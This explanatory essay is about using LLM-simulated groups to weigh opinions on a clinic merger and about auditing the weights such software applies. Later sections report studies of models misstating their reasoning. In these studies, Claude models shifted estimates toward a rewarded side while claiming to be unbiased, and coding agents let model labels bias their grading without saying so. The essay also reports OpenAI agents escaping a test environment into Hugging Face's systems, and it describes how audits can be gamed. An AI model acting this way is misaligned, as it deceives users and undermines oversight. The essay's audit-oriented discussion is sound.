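Recent studies have found that models both understate real differences between groups and invent false ones. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the whole demographic identity in an ordinary prompt changed the answers by less than 2% of their error, and race had the weakest and least stable effect. Both results suggest that models reduce the weight of minority groups. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models also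 invented differences between groups that real people don't show, and that larger models didn't fix the problem. A designer therefore can't correct these errors by raising every minority's weight by the same amount.

Studies disagree about whether models simulate older people more or less accurately, which matters for a clinic whose regular patients may well be older than average. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites one study in which models simulated older Americans better than younger ones. In another, accuracy fell with age, most clearly in Chile, and in a third, models reflected the opinions of Americans over 65 especially badly. The paper concludes that designers need to check the particular model, question and population they plan to use.

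Education shows a more consistent but weak pattern. For *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to imagine being patients and answer questions about hospital documents. On factual questions, all four models' answers were closer to the most common answers of people with degrees than to those of people without. The differences were small, and for two of the models they reversed on a measure that used the full spread of answers. Only one participant was 65 or older, so the study provides little evidence about elderly patients.

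Models can also lose the variety within a group. Ma and colleagues found that simulated patients chose "I don't know" less often than people did. Bean, Payne and colleagues had 1,298 British adults work through medical scenarios, most with a chatbot's help, then repeated the experiment with simulated users (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The simulated users did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people found difficult. A council that tested its plans for the merger on such personas could overlook patients who would struggle to navigate a new hospital system.

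### Whether unreliable simulations should count for less

An unreliable simulation should count for less as evidence of what a group thinks, but the group itself shouldn't lose weight because a model simulates it badly. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, provide a way to do the first without the second. They call a simulation worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a survey of r random people from the group. The best way to combine it with n real respondents is

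(n × survey result + r × simulated result) / (n + r)

On older surveys, the sixteen models tested were each worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Even the best was worth only 13 to 17 on surveys from Africa and Latin America and on a set of global opinion questions. Combining all sixteen raised the figure to just 25, because the models made mostly the same errors.

Suppose the simulation of the clinic's patients is worth 15 respondents and estimates that 45% of the patients favour the merger, while 20% of the patients the council interviews favour it.

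| Method | Patients' support | Total with stakes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 45% | 51% |
| Simulation and 10 interviews | 35% | 44% |
| Simulation and 40 interviews | 27% | 39% |
| Interviews with all 80 patients, no simulation | 20% | 35% |
| Simulation only, patients' weight halved | 45% | 53% |

Halving the patients' weight moves the total further from the true 35%, because it reduces the influence of a group whose support the model already overstates. It would also be unfair. Models tend to do worse on populations with less online presence, so cutting a group's weight whenever its simulation was poor would penalise people for being absent from the training data.

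Forecasts are different because their only aim is accuracy, so it is reasonable to give a badly simulated group less weight whenever that reduces the total error.

The value of r is an average over many questions and may not hold for the council's question. For the best model on the older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the squared error. Bang and colleagues therefore advise keeping human respondents for high-stakes questions and for groups that models represent poorly. The merger may well involve both.

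## How hidden weights can be audited

A council that buys software with undisclosed weights can often infer them from the system's outputs if it can choose the inputs. It then doesn't have to rely on what the supplier says about the weights.

### Changing one group's score at a time

The auditor first lists the groups whose views might affect the result and enters each group's score for each option. The auditor then changes one group's score, keeps the others fixed, and measures how much the output changes. Dividing the change in the output by the change in the score gives that group's weight.

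| Rarely use the clinic | Regular patients | Health professionals | Output | Weight of the changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.0 / 2 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 |

The weights sum to one, so the auditor probably hasn't missed a group. If they summed to 0.8, something the auditor hadn't varied, such as a fourth group, could account for the remaining 0.2. If the council had announced population weights, the test would show that patients have nearly four times their announced weight and professionals ten times theirs.

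Real outputs are usually noisier than this. If a language model's rating varies by about 0.5 between runs, a single comparison measures each weight with a typical error of 0.35, which is larger than two of the three weights. Averaging about 300 repetitions of each comparison would reduce the error to 0.02. The repetitions should vary the wording, because model judges' weights drift with wording, even in a judge that Zheng and colleagues found scores identical text the same way every time.

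*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind. The researchers generated 10,800 freelancer profiles with every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, and a first name suggesting gender and ethnicity. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated how likely each freelancer was to be hired for each of 16 projects. Because each attribute varied independently of the others, regression could estimate its separate effect. Records of past ratings would have worked less well, because experienced freelancers may also charge more and have better reviews, and the records can't show which of these the model rewards. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the ratings. The method is less realistic than using past records, since real freelancers don't come in every combination equally often.

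Gender and ethnicity had little effect on the average rating, but signals such as skills and experience carried different weights for different demographic groups. A single weight for each attribute would have hidden these differences.

### Weights that an audit can't recover

If patients and their carers always give the same scores, no comparison can show how the weight is divided between them. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 produce the same outputs as 0.5 and 0, so the auditor can recover only the total of 0.5. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that the weights in a sum like Harsanyi's are unique if the groups' utilities are linearly independent, which means that no group's utilities are a fixed combination of the others'. The same problem arises if one group's scores always equal the average of two other groups' scores.

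An auditor who can enter the scores directly can test the weights by inventing a case in which patients and carers disagree. But if the software simulates both groups internally and shows only the total, the auditor may never find such a case. Not knowing the weights does no harm until the two groups disagree about a real decision.

The test also can't distinguish a larger weight from scores that were scaled up. Software that doubles the patients' scores before averaging them will look as though it has doubled their weight.

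Some rules have no single set of weights. Suppose the software protects the worst-off group by reporting the lowest of the three scores. If all three start at 5, raising any one of them by 2 changes nothing, so every group seems to have a weight of zero. Lowering any one of them by 2 reduces the output by 2, so every group seems to have a weight of one. If patients start at 3 and the others at 5, patients seem to have all the weight. Auditors can detect such rules by testing several starting points and changing more than one score at a time. For example, when all three scores start at 5, raising them together by 2 increases the output by 2, although raising each one separately changes nothing. The auditor should then describe the rule itself, or list each group's effect at stated starting points, instead of publishing one set of weights.

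### An audit of role-playing agents

Collecting weights from patients, staff and managers is slow, but AI agents that play these roles can supply numbers in minutes. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested in October whether such numbers are reliable enough to use. Their method, LLM-PADA, obtains weights from the agents, checks how the weights change with the situation and the procedure, estimates a range of plausible weights, and tests whether allowing for that range changes the decision.

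In the first experiment, three agents running on a small model played an outpatient clinic's intake worker, clinician and scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the clinician's idle time, and overtime. The researchers used ten invented clinics and four conditions, such as long waits or a session running late. Under every condition, each agent initially gave more relative importance to its own role's concern than the other two did. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's numbers, and in another they also exchanged arguments. For comparison, a formula moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round. The table shows what happened to the 12 role differences, one for each agent under each condition.

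| Procedure | Clearly kept | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents exchange numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agents exchange numbers and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging necessarily preserved the differences, because it pulls the ratings together without changing their order. Discussion often erased or reversed the differences, and it didn't reliably produce agreement. When the session was running late, the agents' weights ended up about twice as far apart as they had started. The agents still disagreed, but their disagreements reflected their assigned roles less and less. In later rounds, 96% of the agents' valid turns cited another agent's argument. In the tests where the researchers had raised the average waiting time, only 9% mentioned it.

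The second experiment inferred weights from choices. Agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between plans for a minor injuries unit attached to an emergency department. Longer opening hours reduced waiting but used more resources. Each pair of plans appeared in both orders. The smaller of two models picked the first plan 86% to 90% of the time, and the larger model picked it 69% to 82% of the time. In extra questions where one plan was better on both waiting and hours, the smaller model still chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 cases, always when the better one came second.

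The researchers could still calculate a weight from these choices. When the smaller model played the patient, the estimated weight on waiting time was 0.70, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 1, so the choices provided almost no evidence of how the agent valued waiting. Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of the choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

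Boresta and colleagues then compared two ways of using the weights: applying their average, or more cautiously, picking the option whose worst result across the plausible weights is least bad. The two methods chose different schedules in ten of 16 outpatient comparisons and different plans in five of six emergency-department comparisons. For the patient simulated by the larger model, the cautious method cut the unit's opening hours from 74 to 56 a week and added about one minute to the average wait. In two cases it chose a compromise plan that no fixed weight would select.

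These differences show that the decisions are sensitive to uncertainty in the weights, but not which decision is better. The count also depends on which methods are compared. Comparing the cautious method with the weights fitted directly to the agents' choices would have produced different plans in three emergency-department cases instead of five. The experiments used fairly small models from one family. They included no real patients or staff, so they test the agents' consistency, not their accuracy.

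### Trying every set of weights

An auditor who can't settle on one set of weights can calculate the result under every possible set. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a method that finds the weights that would make each option the preferred one, then measures what share of all possible weights they make up.

The possible weights for the clinic's three groups form a triangle. Each corner gives one group all the weight, and points inside divide it among the three. Average support for the merger is exactly 50% along a straight line across the triangle. At one end of the line, patients have a quarter of the weight and people who rarely use the clinic have the rest. At the other end, patients and professionals have half each. These ends are three quarters and one half of the way along their sides from the patients' corner, so the line cuts off that corner and 0.75 × 0.5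 = 37.5% of the triangle's area. Average support exceeds half for the other 62.5% of weight combinations.

This doesn't mean merging has a 62.5% chance of being right. The calculation treats every combination of weights as equally likely, including one that gives professionals 95% of the weight, which hardly anyone would defend. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, point out that this usual assumption need not be true. They propose giving more probability to weights that fit choices the decision-maker has already made. That would make the share a better guide to what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker could still be wrong.

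The share of weight combinations for which average support exceeds half also depends on how the auditor divides the town. It is 34% if the auditor splits patients into two groups with the same opinion, and 81% if the auditor splits professionals instead.

Knowing where the result changes is more useful. The merger always has majority support when patients have less than a quarter of the weight and never has it when they have more than half, however the other groups divide the rest. Between those points, the result depends on how much weight professionals get. Residents can argue about whether patients deserve a quarter of the weight much more easily than they can interpret a figure of 62.5%.

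With several options, the share of possible weightings that rank an option first can also undervalue a good compromise. *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis to measure the value* describes an extension that also counts second and lower places, so an option that is rarely first but nearly always second stands out.

A small change in the weights can reverse a decision. In *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, small adjustments to the weights on benefits or risks switched the preferred treatment between the weight-loss drug rimonabant and a placebo. The weights came from a basic website survey of the project's own team, so they were a weak basis for choosing either.

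### A correct total with the wrong groups

Software can apply the right weights and produce the right total while misrepresenting every group, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two groups' answers. When the groups differ in size, a small error in the larger group's figure can offset a large error in the smaller group's. Suppose the town's software puts support for the merger at 45% instead of 20% among patients, and at 57.8% instead of 60% among people who rarely use the clinic. With population weights, the total is still the correct 57.2%, so a council that checked it against a referendum would find a perfect match. If the council then switched to the stakes weights, the software would report 50% support instead of the true 35%.

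To find this problem, the auditor also has to compare each group's simulated answers with those of real members. Varying the groups' scores wouldn't reveal it, because the software combines the scores correctly. For the clinic, even 40 interviews with patients would probably expose a 25-point error, but a town-wide survey that reached only a few patients might not.

### Asking the model

Auditors could ask a model how much weight it gave each group, and models have some ability to answer such questions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each based on random weights. One person, for example, chose between flats by weighing features such as ceiling height. The training data never stated the weights, but the weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with those revealed by the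 models' own choices. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75.

A correlation of 0.5 is too weak for an audit, since the reported weights then account for only a quarter of the variation in the real ones. A model that decides well may still describe its decisions badly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compared two stages in the training of one model. From the earlier stage to the later one, the correlation between the intended weights and those revealed by the model's choices rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while the correlation between its reported weights and those revealed by its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Someone who looked only at the quality of the decisions would see little difference between the two stages.

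Atkinson and colleagues could distinguish models that reported accurately from those that didn't by examining their internals. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network. The method requires access to a model's internals, and so far they have tested it only on 32 pairs of models trained for the purpose.

Models that haven't had this special training also explain their choices imperfectly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between drugs, policies or software products described by four attributes. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one identified by the fitted weights only 61% of the time. Errors in the fitted weights may explain some mismatches. The models almost never named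 an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

In other tests, some models denied being influenced by something that did change their answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed one detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one test, a user asked for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive money if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude models often kept revising their estimates until they reached that side, while repeating in their reasoning that they were being unbiased. Qwen and Gemini models more often admitted what they were doing.

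Another of their tests is more like the clinic's case. Coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and mostly didn't mention that the labels had affected the grades. Telling them to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The town's auditor could similarly submit the same comment about the merger twice, once from "a regular patient" and once from "a hospital doctor". If the software gives the doctor's version more influence, the auditor has little reason to trust its claim that it treats all comments equally.

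### What the council should disclose

Audits are easier when the council has made specific, testable claims. A useful record for the merger would include at least the following:

| Item | Example | What residents can check |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Three, divided by use of the clinic, with villagers excluded | Whether anyone is missing or counted twice |
| Weights | 0.357, 0.635 and 0.008 | Whether the software really applies them |
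| Reasons | The merger matters 20 times as much to a regular patient | Whether the reasons support the numbers |
| Author | A citizens' assembly, advised by the supplier | Who had an interest in the result |
| Date | One week before the first simulation | Whether anyone adjusted the weights to suit the result |
| Alternatives tested | Ratios of 1, 5 and 20, giving 57%, 48% and 35% support | Whether the conclusion depends on the ratio |

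The council should publish every set of weights that it or its supplier tried, because someone who tries ten ratios and publishes one can get almost any result without making a false statement. It should also publish each group's estimated support before weighting, so that residents can calculate the total with their own weights.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) is a good example of such disclosure. It ranks language models by how well they simulate survey respondents, using a score with five weighted components. The paper gives the default weights, explains the choice, shows results under several alternatives, and lets users enter their own. Under one alternative, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.50 with the default ranking, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the weights.

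### What auditors need access to

Publishing a table of weights doesn't prove that a system uses them. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose information about their systems, but that auditors who can't see inside a system can't independently verify that information. These auditors therefore rely only on the system's answers to their own questions.

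The access auditors need depends on what they suspect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with varying amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's internals. More data and computing power helped more than access to the internals when auditors were estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Both results come from small models built for the experiment, so they may not apply to large language models.

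Measuring weights resembles the first task. The town's auditor would mainly need permission to ask many questions, using inputs they choose, and to see each group's estimate before the software combines them. The auditor would also need proof that the version being tested is the one the council uses. Checking whether the supplier has tampered with the answers would require deeper access.

Outside investigators don't always get even basic access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor working under these conditions couldn't run even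 the three-group test.

### Gaming an audit

Companies can make an unfair system look fair to auditors, which is called fairwashing. A supplier that recognises test questions could apply the announced weights to those and different weights to everything else. Tests with artificially tidy inputs are the easiest to recognise, because no real town would have three groups that all score every option at 5. Tests that use realistic comments and change only the group label are harder to recognise, but they give noisier measurements.

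Several councils using the same software could pool their tests, since each may have too few realistic cases, but auditors may have conflicts of interest too. In simulations by Biswas and colleagues, 20 honest auditors tested a model that flagged comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at rates 23 percentage points apart. Adding two dishonest auditors who submitted invented counts made the model appear fair, and adding a third reversed the apparent gap. Ignoring unusual results would be a poor defence, because honest auditors who serve unusual populations also get unusual results.

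Biswas and colleagues instead have auditors report in rounds and give less weight to anyone whose new counts don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, models with large or moderate gaps never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the threshold remained harder to judge. The defence also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the company can't recognise the auditors' questions.

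A council can also game an audit without changing the weights. It could give patients the 63.5% weight it promised but write a patient persona who has a car and likes the hospital. The weights would pass every test, but most of the patients' opposition would disappear from the total. An auditor therefore needs to see the persona prompts and compare the personas' answers with those of real patients.

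Even an honest audit with full access can only compare the weights in use with the weights the council announced. Suppose the council announced 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the auditor measures those numbers. The auditor would get the same result whether an assembly chose them after weeks of hearing evidence or a programmer entered them as placeholders and forgot to change them. A patient who thinks 0.3 is too low has to argue that patients have more at stake or know something the others don't, and further measurement of the software won't settle that argument.
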